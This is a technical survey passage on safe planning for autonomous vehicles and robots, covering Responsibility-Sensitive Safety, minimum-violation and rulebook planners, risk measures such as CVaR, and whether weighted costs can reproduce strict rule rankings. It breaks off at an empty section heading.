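The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than *b*_f and does not reverse. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 m, and a rear car that does only what the rules require will hit it at about 6 m/s. Assuming unlimited braking would remove this risk but raise the required following distance to 81.5 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these limits because these limits determine what every driver may expect of others.

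RSS needs these assumptions because a car surrounded by other vehicles on a busy highway cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. It therefore guarantees only that the car will not cause an accident, not that it will never be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base the rules on the legal duty of care and require drivers to allow for other people's reasonable mistakes. If all road users followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents.

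Nolte and colleagues show what can happen when a car's motion is planned without assuming that other road users will behave sensibly. In their example, a parked van hides part of the pavement as another car approaches. If the planner allows for any movement by the oncoming car and for pedestrians emerging from behind the van, the possibly occupied space begins 5 m ahead. At 10 m/s, the car needs 5.56 m to stop even when braking hard at 9 m/s², so no plan satisfies the constraints. Even with milder assumptions, the only safe action is to stop. Drivers pass parked vans every day by trusting others to behave sensibly. RSS does something similar by limiting the speed at which a car may approach a hidden area.

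A proof is attractive here because testing can't easily replace it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that an hour of human driving carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident. Showing statistically that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to its planning software would mean starting over. But the proof covers only the car's decisions. Nolte and colleagues object that its core assumes all sensors work correctly, which they consider unrealistic. The original paper treats sensing errors separately, with redundant sensors and a statistical argument.

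Other researchers have checked parts of the mathematics by machine. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the car avoids longitudinal collisions, meaning those in the direction of the lane. It then derives Python code from the model in a way that preserves the proof, and adds monitors that report when a simulated car departs from the model. This rules out many errors in the algebra and the code, but the proof still depends on assumptions about other drivers.

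Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, values RSS for breaking safety into conditions that people can check, whatever software drives the car. A company can use the conditions to test a finished planner or to override it on the road. Mobileye uses RSS in its own driving systems. The engineering association IEEE published a related standard, IEEE 2846, in 2022. It lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model should make about other road users, such as how hard they may brake, but does not set the values, so two companies could follow the standard and still keep very different distances from other road users.

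### Monitors that can interrupt the task

A barrier function or an RSS rule covers a hazard that somebody has written as a formula. Some hazards are harder to write this way, and a planner's model may leave them out. *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, by Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, addresses these hazards with metareasoning, in which a system reasons about its own decision-making. A main decision process handles normal driving, and separate exception handlers deal with particular kinds of trouble. The system tracks how likely each exception is and decides whether to continue as usual or run a handler.

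Svegliato and colleagues extended the idea to safety in *Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2022). One process carries out the robot's task while several safety processes run alongside it, each monitoring one hazard, such as crevices or dust storms for a planetary rover. Each safety process recommends adjustments to the robot's actions, such as slowing the wheels or changing direction. A conflict resolver combines these recommendations to keep the hazards from becoming severe while disrupting the task as little as possible.

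The design resembles shared control, except that the robot's own task planner takes the driver's place. Engineers can add a new concern without rebuilding the planner. But the safety processes estimate how severe a hazard may become instead of enforcing a limit the robot can never cross, and the evidence for the approach comes from a simulated rover. The robot is also unprotected from any hazard that nobody has written a safety process for.

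## What should a vehicle do when it cannot obey every rule?

In a hypothetical example, a van has broken down on a two-lane road and blocks the car behind it. The oncoming lane to the left is empty, but it lies across a solid line. On the right, there is just enough room to drive between the van and a cyclist. The car can cross the line, pass the cyclist too closely, or stay stopped until somebody tows the van away.

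| Plan | Shortfall from a 1.5 m gap to the cyclist | Time over the solid line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the line | 0 m | 4 s | 0 s |
| Squeeze past the cyclist | 0.7 m | 0 s | 0 s |
| Stay stopped | 0 m | 0 s | 600 s |

If the planner treats the gap, the line and steady progress as hard constraints, it finds no plan, because every option breaks one of them. The designer could make all three soft, but would then have to decide how many seconds of delay to accept for each extra metre of clearance. Minimum-violation planning instead ranks the rules and looks for the plan that breaks the most important ones least.

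Each plan in the table breaks exactly one rule, so under any strict ranking the car breaks the lowest-ranked rule. If the order is cyclist, line, progress, the car waits ten minutes behind the van, but if progress ranks above the line, it crosses the line.

### Rules that a computer can check

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL), the best-known version, has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", so a designer can write "always in the right lane" or "eventually at the destination" without ambiguity.

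*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) gives each LTL rule a reward and searches for the plan whose satisfied rules have the highest total. Its model is a finite set of regions in which every move has a known result. Trying every subset of ten rules would take 1,024 searches, but the paper's algorithm needs only one.

When a planner adds up rewards for the rules it satisfies, lower-priority rules can together outweigh a higher-priority one. Suppose keeping clear of the cyclist earns 5, making progress 4 and respecting the line 2. Crossing the line while satisfying the other two rules scores 9, so the car crosses. But if the only way to keep clear of the cyclist broke both other rules, it would score 5, while squeezing past would score 6, and the car would squeeze past. Each rule also counts as either satisfied or broken,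 so once the car has crossed the line for one second, staying on the wrong side for the rest of the trip does not lower its score further.

*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) measures how long the car breaks each rule. A rule's "level of unsafety" is the least time that would have to be cut from the trajectory for the rest to obey the rule, multiplied by the rule's priority. Crossing the line for 4 s gives a level of 4 if the priority is 1. The designer sorts the rules into ordered groups. The planner adds the levels within each group and compares the totals lexicographically, so the priorities still act as weights within a group. Among equally good trajectories, the planner chooses the fastest.

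Their algorithm, MVRRT*, works in three steps:

- It samples possible states of the car at random and links them with short motions that the car can carry out, forming a graph.
- It turns each rule into an automaton, a small machine that reads labels such as "right lane" along the trajectory and has no valid move when the car breaks the rule. The algorithm adds the missing moves and charges for them in proportion to their duration and the rule's priority.
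- It combines the graph with the automata, so that each node records both the car's state and the status of every rule. The cheapest path to the goal through this larger graph is the least-violating plan.

As the algorithm adds samples, its plan converges with probability 1 to the best possible trajectory, but the theorem gives no bound on how poor the plan may be after a finite number of samples. The proof assumes that at least one trajectory reaches the goal and that the equations of motion describe the car exactly. The labels depend only on the model's state, so that state would have to include any moving cyclist. Reyes Castro and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on an autonomous system for on-demand urban transport.

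The order of the conditions matters as much as the ranking of the rules. The planner first requires the car to reach its goal, then minimises violations among the trajectories that do. The car therefore cannot stay behind the van for ever, and it crosses the line if the rule about the cyclist ranks higher. But if collision avoidance were only one of the ranked rules, the planner would accept a crash whenever every route to the goal involved one. Reyes Castro and colleagues write that a car should avoid collisions at all times, so the designer has to impose that as a hard constraint.

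### Rules without a complete ranking

Many people would put the cyclist's safety before the rule against crossing the solid line, but fewer could say whether that rule should come before avoiding a ten-minute delay. A rulebook, which Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets the designer leave those last two priorities unranked.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) restates the definition of a rulebook as a set of rules related by a preorder. Each rule is a function that gives 0 if the vehicle complies and a larger number for a worse violation. Each rule can have its own measure, such as the kinetic energy transferred in a collision or the distance the car strays from its lane. One rule may rank above another, two may rank equally, or the designer may leave them incomparable, as in Wongpiromsarn's example of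 the safety of property and the safety of animals.

The preorder on rules determines how to compare plans. Plan *x* is at least as good as plan *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* breaks less. It is strictly better if *y* is not also at least as good as *x*. With a complete ranking, this is the ordinary lexicographic order.

Suppose the designer ranks the cyclist rule above both the line rule and the progress rule, but does not rank those two against each other. Crossing the line and staying stopped are both strictly better than squeezing past the cyclist, because each does better on the cyclist rule, which outranks the rule it does worse on. Crossing and staying stopped both leave the cyclist enough room, so they do equally well on the cyclist rule. Crossing is worse on the line and staying stopped is worse on progress, so neither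 plan is at least as good as the other. Both are optimal, since no plan is strictly better than either. If the designer ranked none of the three rules against each other, all three plans would be optimal.

If the line and progress rules had equal rank and each plan did better on one of them, the plans would be incomparable, because under the definition only a strictly higher rule can make up for a violation. To choose between the plans, the designer would have to combine the two violations into one number or rank one rule above the other.

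*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) uses the result that any rulebook can be refined into a complete ranking that contradicts none of its preferences. A plan that is optimal under the refined ranking is also optimal under the original rulebook. In the blocked lane, the refinement may rank either not crossing the line or making progress first, and the car's behaviour depends on which. The theorem guarantees consistency with the designer's stated preferences, but the preference between these two rules comes from the refinement.

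Combining rules of equal priority needs care. In a merging example, Wongpiromsarn combines the headway rules for the cars ahead and behind by taking the larger violation. If two plans both leave the gap behind 1 s too short, but one leaves the gap in front 0.5 s too short and the other 0.8 s, the original rulebook prefers the first plan, all else being equal. The combined rule treats the plans as tied, so the choice depends on comfort.

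### Measuring how far and how long

An LTL rule is either satisfied or violated, so planners that use LTL need a separate measure of how badly a plan violates a rule. Signal temporal logic (STL) has a built-in measure called robustness. Each basic condition is expressed as a number that should not fall below zero, such as the distance in metres from the edge of the car to the edge of its lane. The robustness of "always in the lane" is the lowest value of that number during the plan, and the robustness of "eventually in the lane" is the highest. If a car strays as far as 0.8 m outside its lane, its robustness for "always in the lane" is −0.8, a violation of 0.8.

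Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, built a planner on this measure and found that it ignores how long a violation lasts. If one car passes the broken-down van by going 0.8 m over the line and then returns to its lane, and another goes equally far over and never returns, both have a robustness of −0.8, because only the worst moment counts. A measure of duration alone does not distinguish a small excursion from a large one.

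Their own measure is the sum of the distance and the weighted remaining duration of the violation. In their traffic tests, a plan has 15 steps of 0.2 s, and the weight makes each extra step outside the lane count about as much as an extra metre of distance. The strict ranking avoids weighing one rule against another, but distance is still weighed against duration within a single rule.

Two plans that break the same rule rarely break it to exactly the same degree, just as two plans rarely have exactly the same travel time. Halder and colleagues therefore sort each rule's violations into levels and compare only the levels. Their overtaking example has five trajectories and ranks collision avoidance first, progress second and lane keeping third.

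| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Overtakes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Makes the most progress but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Stays in the lane | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Hits the obstacle | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The planner picks the first row. If it compared exact values, it would rank the third row above the second, because the third trajectory gets slightly further. With levels, the two tie on progress, so the planner ranks them by lane keeping.

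Levels serve much the same purpose as slack, but their boundaries are fixed in advance, so two nearly equal violations on either side of a boundary still count as different. The boundary at zero is the sharpest, because level 0 contains only plans with no violation. A plan that takes the car one centimetre over the line ranks below one that keeps it inside, however the two compare on lower-priority rules.

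### Twelve rules in simulated traffic

Halder and colleagues tested the planner with 12 ranked rules on scenarios from CommonRoad, a public benchmark for motion planning. The highest-ranked rules limit speed and steering angle, and the next ones require avoiding collisions and making way for an ambulance. Safe distances, lane keeping, priority at intersections and the speed limit come next, followed by traffic flow, comfort and the schedule. The collision rule is either broken or not, while each rule ranked below it has 31 levels of violation.

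In one scenario, the car has to turn left at a busy intersection. When an ambulance approaches from behind, the car moves to the right, out of its lane, because making way for an ambulance ranks above lane keeping. It returns after the ambulance has passed. As the car starts to cross the intersection, an impatient driver cuts in front, so it brakes hard and then follows.

Under the same ranking, the car would wait behind the broken-down van if it could stop at a safe distance, which is an odd result. The traffic-flow rule does not apply when a slow vehicle is ahead in the same lane, so waiting would break only the schedule rule. That rule ranks last, below lane keeping, which is sixth. The same paper's overtaking example ranks progress above lane keeping, so the best plan there is to drive round. The planner would be working correctly in both cases.

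Halder and colleagues also compared their planner on 1,750 scenarios with the usual procedure of optimising one rule at a time. Their planner combines all the levels into a single number, so it solves only one problem. It took 0.38 s on average, against 4.9 s for the usual procedure. That is still longer than the 0.2 s between planning steps in the intersection test.

The one-at-a-time procedure found no feasible plan in 51.3 per cent of scenarios. These failures came from the implementation, since any finite set of candidates contains a least-violating plan. At each stage, the implementation drew random trajectories and discarded those that fell short of the results already achieved on higher rules, which often left none. Where both methods found a plan, their plans were nearly identical in quality.

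Halder and colleagues then gave five other solvers roughly the same number of trajectories to evaluate. Their own solver did at least as well as random search in 93.1 per cent of scenarios, and at least as well as Frenetix, an existing trajectory planner, in 74.2 per cent. In the other 25.8 per cent, Frenetix found a plan with a lower total violation score, so the "minimum-violation" planner missed the minimum in at least those scenarios. They acknowledge that a finite number of samples cannot guarantee the best plan.

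Even the true minimum would depend on how the planner models the road. It plans 3 s ahead and assumes that other road users keep their current velocity. Passing a van can easily take longer than that, so the plan may end with the car still in the oncoming lane and an approaching car not yet within the planning horizon. The plan breaks only the lane-keeping rule, but the car may have no safe way to finish the manoeuvre.

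Halder and colleagues propose that an ordinary planner first look for a trajectory that obeys every rule. If it fails, a second program may try to repair the trajectory, and the minimum-violation planner runs only if there is still no trajectory that obeys every rule. Because the minimum-violation planner's plans break rules on purpose, they write that a safety operator or an automatic verification system should approve each one. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. In the blocked lane, the planner would propose crossing the line, and the operator or verification system would have to establish that the oncoming lane is clear.

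Little is publicly known about the use of these methods in commercial vehicles. Halder and Kiltz list the car-parts supplier ZF Friedrichshafen as an affiliation, but they tested their method only in simulation and left trials on a real vehicle to future work. Several developers of rulebooks worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company that later became part of Motional. This does not show whether Motional's cars use a rulebook to choose manoeuvres, or how one performs on the road.

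### When the pedestrian's next move is uncertain

The planners described so far score a plan as if its outcome were known. But a car has to choose before it knows what other people will do, and its choice can influence them. In an example from Wongpiromsarn's paper on evaluating trajectories, a car travels at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. If the car doesn't slow down, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that one of them enters the road. If it brakes at up to 3 m/s², the chance rises to 1 per cent, because a pedestrian may take the slowing as an invitation to cross. If it brakes harder than that, the chance is 2 per cent.

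The car has four plans. The violation of the collision rule is the square of the impact speed, and the last column gives the average violation over the worst 1 per cent of outcomes.

| Plan | Chance that a pedestrian enters | Violation if one does | Expected violation | Average of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | 22.5 |
| Slow at 1 m/s² | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | 175 |
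| Brake at 4.5 m/s² | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep speed, move 1 m sideways | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a pedestrian at 54 km/h gives an expected violation of 0.225. So does touching a pedestrian at 0.47 m/s, slower than walking pace, on every trip. A planner that ranks options by expected violation therefore ranks the two equally.

Looking only at the worst case is also flawed, because it ignores how likely a collision is. It favours slowing gently over keeping speed, since 175 is less than 225, even though slowing makes a collision ten times as likely.

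Wongpiromsarn lets the designer choose a risk measure for each rule, such as the expected value, the worst case, or one of two measures from finance. Value at risk (VaR) at 99 per cent is the smallest violation that the plan has at least a 99 per cent chance of not exceeding. It is zero for both keeping speed and slowing gently, because each has at most a 1 per cent chance of a collision. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 99 per cent averages the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, so it also reflects how severe they are. The last column of the table shows this measure. At 99.9 per cent, CVaR is 225 for keeping speed and 175 for slowing gently, which reverses their order at 99 per cent.

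Each rule also has a threshold. The planner counts only the risk above it:

max(risk − threshold, 0).

Like the thresholds in lexicographic reinforcement learning, this creates ties that lower-ranked rules can break. In the example, avoiding pedestrian collisions ranks first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and comfort come below them, with no ranking between the two.

If the designer uses VaR at 99.9 per cent with a threshold of zero, keeping speed is optimal, because a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision is acceptable and the plan breaks no other rule. A slightly higher VaR level excludes that plan. The car then brakes to a stop if the lane-keeping threshold is below 1 m, and moves sideways if the threshold is 1 m or more.

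Wongpiromsarn calls a plan safe if no rule's risk exceeds its threshold, which can be far from the ordinary meaning of the word. In the example, slowing gently becomes the preferred plan if, for instance, the designer uses the worst case with a collision threshold of 175. With that threshold, a plan can count as safe even if the vehicle hits a pedestrian at 13.2 m/s, or about 48 km/h.

A missing rule can do as much harm as a loose threshold. The example was inspired by an incident in Romania, where a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road. The four rules cover collisions with pedestrians but not with cars, so if the lane-keeping threshold is 1 m or more, moving sideways satisfies all four even when a car is coming.

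Wongpiromsarn proves three main results. First, the planner can never prefer plan A to B, B to C and C to A. Second, if at least one plan keeps every risk within its threshold, the optimal plans are exactly those that do. These plans are tied, so the rulebook does not rank the one with the lowest chance of a collision above the others. Third, any plan that has less excess risk than an optimal plan on one rule must have a chance of doing worse than the optimal plan on another rule that is not lower in priority. This result requires only that the risk measure never rates larger violations as less risky.

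These results make a choice explainable, because an engineer can point to the rule that decided between two plans and to the events in which it mattered. But the proofs take the probabilities as given. If slowing down prompts far fewer people to cross than the model predicts, the choice may be wrong even though the explanation is just as clear.

### Merging within risk limits

A person can compute the risk of each of four plans by hand, but a planner choosing from a continuous range of steering and speed profiles has to search. Wongpiromsarn's paper on optimal control gives a search method that needs only a way to evaluate the risk of any chosen policy, meaning a set of numbers that fixes the car's path and speed. It does not need a formula for the risk.

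The method divides the space of policies into boxes and evaluates the risk at the centre of each one. It also needs a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the risk can change as the policy changes. If the risk at the centre is 5, the constant is 2 and no point in the box is more than 1 unit from the centre, every policy in the box has a risk between 3 and 7. The method discards boxes that cannot contain a best policy and splits the others. It handles the rules in order of priority and carries forward to the next rule only the policies that meet the limits found so far.

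The search can stop at any time and give, for each rule, an upper bound on how far its policy's excess risk is from the best available at that stage. Wongpiromsarn proves that these bounds hold after any finite amount of computation and that they shrink to zero under further assumptions about the sampling. Both results require correct Lipschitz constants and exact evaluations of the risk.

The test was a simulated merge at 15 m/s into a gap between two cars. Collision avoidance ranked first, followed by how hard the car behind had to brake, the headway to both cars, and comfort. The first three rules used conditional value at risk (CVaR). The search started from a smooth path that ignored the other cars and exceeded the threshold for the rear car's braking by 0.28 m/s². It returned a path that met the thresholds for the first three rules and reduced the comfort violation from 0.6 to 0.4.

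These thresholds are looser than the names of the rules suggest. The headway rule requires a three-second gap, but its threshold allows an average shortfall of two seconds in the worst tenth of scenarios, which leaves an average gap of one second. For collisions, the violation is measured as how deeply two vehicles overlap, and the average over the worst 5 per cent of scenarios may reach 1.5 cm. With 200 scenarios, a policy could let the cars overlap by 15 cm in one of the worst ten and still satisfy the collision rule, provided they did not overlap in the other nine.

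The search took about 50 ms, fast enough to replan 20 times a second, but this excludes the time to simulate the other drivers and evaluate the risk. The planner needed about 370 risk evaluations per run. Wongpiromsarn expects a neural network to replace the simulation in practice, and leaves the resulting errors in the bounds to future work.

The Lipschitz constants came from sampling pairs of policies and adding a margin, so the test does not prove the condition that the bounds depend on. The 200 scenarios are also a small sample for rare events. If a dangerous driver behaviour occurs in one merge out of 1,000, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the 200 scenarios contains it. The search could then report a gap of zero for the collision rule even though no scenario tested that behaviour.

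## Can a strict ranking be computed in real time, and can weights replace it?

A car that replans ten times a second has 100 ms to compute each plan. The standard procedure for ranked objectives solves one optimisation problem per rank, and the best value from each problem becomes a constraint on the next. Halder and colleagues' version took 4.9 s per plan. A weighted sum requires solving only one problem, so designers commonly give safety a huge weight and comfort a small one, and expect the result to match the ranking.

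### Ranked tasks as linear equations

Robot arms have followed strict rankings for decades, because over a very short time step their tasks are linear equations. Suppose *x*₁ is the speed of a robot's base along a corridor and *x*₂ is the speed at which its arm extends. The hand then moves at *x*₁ + *x*₂. Task 1 is to move the hand at a speed of 1, so *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1. Task 2 is to keep both speeds as close to 1 as possible, measured by the squared distance from (1, 1). The robot can't do both perfectly, since two speeds of 1 would move the hand at 2.

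Every solution of task 1 has the form (0.5 + *z*, 0.5 − *z*). Changing *z* shifts speed between the base and the arm without changing the hand's speed. These changes form the null space of task 1. The controller may change only *z* to improve task 2, whose cost is 0.5 + 2*z*². This cost is lowest at *z* = 0, so the ranked answer is (0.5, 0.5).

For a robot with many joints, task 1 becomes a matrix equation *A*₁*x* = *b*₁, and its solutions are

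*x* = *A*₁⁺*b*₁ + (*I* − *A*₁⁺*A*₁)*z*.

Here *A*₁⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest solution, and the bracketed term projects any motion *z* onto the null space. The controller puts this expression into task 2, solves for *z*, and uses any remaining freedom for task 3. Du and colleagues trace the method to 1981 work by Hanafusa, Yoshikawa and Nakamura, which Siciliano and Slotine extended to any number of tasks in 1991.

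Projection handles equations but not limits. If the base can go no faster than 0.3, (0.5, 0.5) is impossible and the best choice left is (0.3, 0.7). A quadratic program finds it by minimising the squared distance subject to the equation and the limit. Kanoun, Lamiraux and Wieber (2011) wrote ranked tasks as a sequence of quadratic programs. Each program finds the smallest possible shortfall for its task, and the next program may not increase it. *Hierarchical quadratic programming* (Escande, Mansard and Wieber, 2014) presented a solver for such sequences that copes better with large problems. Du and colleagues treat this solver as the state of the art, and their own implementation of this kind of controller took 17 ms per step with three ranks.

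### Ranking a whole second of motion

A controller of this kind chooses only the robot's next velocity, whereas Du and colleagues' hierarchical task MPC ranks tasks over the next second, in ten steps of 0.1 s. An arm's motion over a full second is not linear, so each rank needs a nonlinear program. To save time, they run only one iteration of the solver per rank. The controller then takes 63 ms on average and runs ten times a second. Even a fully converged solution would be only locally optimal, meaning no small change to the plan would improve it.

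Du and colleagues found that the solver converged better when they protected a higher-ranked task by limiting its tracking error separately at each step and in each direction, rather than by preventing its total error over the predicted second from rising. They also let the error exceed each limit by a small tolerance. In simulation, raising this tolerance from about 1 mm to 1 cm helped the base reach its target sooner, but the hand's average error rose from 3.07 to 3.42 mm. Even the 1 mm tolerance did not keep the hand's error within 1 mm, because the constraint applies to the predicted motion, and the executed motion differs from it.

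Du and colleagues ran 25 tests on the real robot in which the hand had to stay still while the base drove towards a point out of reach and then returned. The base stopped where the arm was fully stretched, as the ranking requires. On the way back, its tracking error was 42 per cent lower than with the older method, hierarchical quadratic programming. They had tuned both controllers on the outward leg, and they acknowledge that the older method would need different settings to compete on the return.

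In another test, the robot made deliveries to three people and finished 2.3 times faster than a controller that completed each task before starting the next. The robot saved time by driving to the next person while its hand was still busy. A weighted sum might achieve much of this gain too, but the two methods were not compared.

Du and colleagues also had to use penalties, because sensor noise can make a problem with hard constraints unsolvable. On the robot, they replaced the limits on collisions, positions and speeds with steep penalties. The tasks kept their ranking, but how well the robot stayed clear of obstacles depended on the penalties' settings.

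### Squared and absolute penalties

Whether a weight can reproduce the ranked answer (0.5, 0.5) depends on the form of the penalty. With a squared penalty, the controller minimises

*W*(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)² + (*x*₁ − 1)² + (*x*₂ − 1)².

Both speeds then equal (*W* + 1)/(2*W* + 1), which is always above 0.5. With an absolute-value penalty, the first term is *W*|*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1|, and any weight of at least 1 makes both speeds exactly 0.5.

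| Weight *W* | Each speed, squared penalty | Error in task 1, squared penalty | Each speed, absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.524 | 0.048 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Each possible plan can be plotted as a point, with the violation of task 1 on the horizontal axis and the cost of task 2 on the vertical axis. The ranked answer is the lowest point with zero violation. Minimising a weighted sum is like raising a straight line of slope −*W* from below until it touches the set of points. The line touches at the ranked answer only if it is at least as steep as the set's lower edge at that point.

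In the example, accepting a violation *v* lowers the cost of task 2 to (1 − *v*)²/2. The slope of this edge at *v* = 0 is −1, so a weight of 1 is enough to prevent any violation. If the horizontal axis shows the squared violation *s* instead, the edge is (1 − √*s*)²/2, which is vertical at zero, so no finite weight is enough. Whatever the weight, a small enough violation adds less to the squared penalty than it removes from the cost of task 2.

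### Certifying a weight

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues extended this analysis to any number of ranks in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (August 2026). They prove that a set of weights reproduces the ranked plan if and only if the corresponding flat surface touches the set of achievable results at that plan. With absolute penalties and linear rules, a computer can find all the valid weights by linear methods, then pick the centre of the largest ball that fits among them so that small errors do not matter. With squared penalties, they prove that no finite weight is exact if the lower-ranked objectives push against a rule that the ranked plan only just satisfies. The violation then shrinks in proportion to 1/*W*, as in the table.

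The theorem holds if the set of possible plans is bounded and includes its edges, the set and all the costs are convex, and only one plan ranks best. Convexity means that a blend of two possible plans is also possible and costs no more than the same blend of their costs. The robot example meets these conditions if both speeds have limits. A car passing a box in the road does not, because it can go left or right but the average of the two plans hits the box. Hajieghrary and colleagues work around this by approximating the car's motion with linear equations near its previous plan, so a certificate covers one approximate problem at one moment.

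Weights can reproduce a ranked plan without giving the higher-ranked rule a larger weight. In one of their examples, the planner minimises −2*z*₁ − *z*₂ with both coordinates between 0 and 10, and the rule *z*₁ + *z*₂ ≤ 8 ranks above the rule *z*₁ ≤ 3. The ranked plan is (3, 5), and any two weights of at least 1 reproduce it, even if they are equal. The order of the rules makes no difference here because both can hold at once.

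This also affects how to read their main finding about weights. They computed certificates from recorded driving situations in the nuPlan simulator, with rules in three tiers for safety, law and comfort. In nine of the eleven scenario types that yielded a usable certificate, the weights were equal or close to 2:1:1, far from the customary 100:10:1. But in the three types with equal weights, each weight was 50 million, the midpoint of the permitted range from 1 to 100 million. Almost any weights in that range would have worked, and they came out equal because the method picks a central value. In the other two types, the weights were about 168:1:1 and 1,503:1:1, more unequal than the customary ones.

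### How long a certificate lasts

A slight change to the robot example can make its weight too low. If the target of task 2 moves from (1, 1) to (2, 2), the ranked answer is still (0.5, 0.5), but the weight now has to be at least 3. With the old weight of 1, both speeds become 1.5 and the hand moves three times as fast as it should.

A weight of 1,000 would be exact for both targets. With several ranks, making every weight enormous is not enough, because each weight must also be large enough compared with the ones below it. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) points out that very uneven weights make solvers numerically unstable.

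Hajieghrary and colleagues measured how long certificates remain valid during driving. They took snapshots every 2.5 s in 14 types of scenario. No type had a single set of weights that reproduced the ranked plan in all of its snapshots. Weights computed for one snapshot were valid in another snapshot of the same type in 85 of 219 cases. In one episode behind a slow car, they repeated the test every 0.1 s. Only 9 of 82 certificates were still valid at the next step, and none lasted longer than 0.3 s. The set of rules that limited the plan changed at almost every step.

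They therefore tested a guarded controller, which uses the weighted sum but switches to the standard procedure when a monitor indicates that the weights may have expired. The monitor checks whether the plan satisfies the same tiers as at calibration. It caught only 55 per cent of the cases in which the weights had expired and raised a false alarm in 17 per cent of the others.

| Controller | Median time per step |
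|---|---|
| Calibrated weights only | 1.14 s |
| Guarded | 6.10 s |
| Standard procedure at every step | 10.85 s |

None of the three came near 100 ms, although Hajieghrary and colleagues stress that these were unoptimised prototypes. The guarded controller ran the standard procedure on 35 per cent of steps, above the 20 per cent limit they had set in advance.

Calibration made the weighted controller behave more like the ranked one. With calibrated weights, 46 per cent of its violations in the legal tier matched a violation in the standard procedure's run, compared with 23 per cent with the customary weights. These figures measure how closely the controller followed the ranking, not how well it drove. When Hajieghrary and colleagues compared total violations in order of priority, calibrated weights did better than customary ones in five scenarios, worse in four and the same in two.

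The guarded controller beat the standard procedure in nine of eleven scenarios. Hajieghrary and colleagues call this result exploratory because it does not pass their corrected significance test, but their suggested explanation is plausible. The standard procedure finds the best-ranked plan for only the next three seconds, and a sequence of such plans may not produce the best-ranked trip. Accepting a small violation now may prevent a larger one after those three seconds.

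The standard procedure produced the intended priorities when compared with an older controller that put all rules in one tier. Based on the median of five runs, the older controller's car overlapped other vehicles in 7 of 16 scenarios. Ranking the rules removed the overlap in six of those seven, while comfort violations rose by a median of 596 per cent.

### Preferences that no weights reproduce

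The certificates apply to one ranking at one moment. Wray and colleagues' 2015 model lets the ranking change with the state. In their four-state example, no single set of weights can replace the ranking, because one part of the state space needs a weight of 1/3 on the first objective and the other needs 2/3.

Two invented junctions show how this happens. At each one, the car can save a second of travel by adding a second of tiring driving. An attentive driver, for whom time ranks first, should accept this trade, while a tired driver, for whom fatigue ranks first, should refuse it. If the weights on time and fatigue add up to 1, accepting requires a weight on time above 1/2 and refusing requires one below 1/2.

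A weighted sum can also miss the plan that slack would select. Suppose the trip home has a fourth route, D, that takes 640 s with 50 s of tired driving. If tired driving ranks first with 50 s of slack, the planner can use C or D, and it picks D because it is 20 s faster. A weighted sum ranks D above C only if the weight on tired driving is below 0.4, and above B only if the weight is over 3.4, so no weight selects D. Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*, describe the general problem that a weighted sum reaches only the outer, convex part of the Pareto-optimal set.

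More complicated formulas do not solve the problem when costs vary continuously. Penlington and colleagues cite a 1954 result by Debreu, and Razzaq and colleagues prove a version for robot trajectories. If a formula gave every pair of costs (*a*, *b*) a single score that matched the ranking, then for each value of *a*, the pairs (*a*, 0) and (*a*, 1) would have different scores, with an interval between them. The intervals for different values of *a* could not overlap, because every pair with a lower *a* must score better than every pair with a higher one. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contains, but there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such formula exists.

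Shakerinava and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from preferences over gambles. A planner that scores a safe arrival as 1, staying parked as 0 and a crash as −1,000,000 chooses driving over staying parked whenever the chance of a crash is below about one in a million. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never removes it, whereas the "safety first" axiom allows no threshold. No single number can represent a crash under that axiom, so the reward needs at least two components.

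These impossibility results cover all possible costs or gambles at once. A planner choosing from a short list can often use weights instead. Among routes A, B and C, any weight above 0.9 on tired driving gives the same answer as ranking tired driving first.

### A reward that preserves the order of rules

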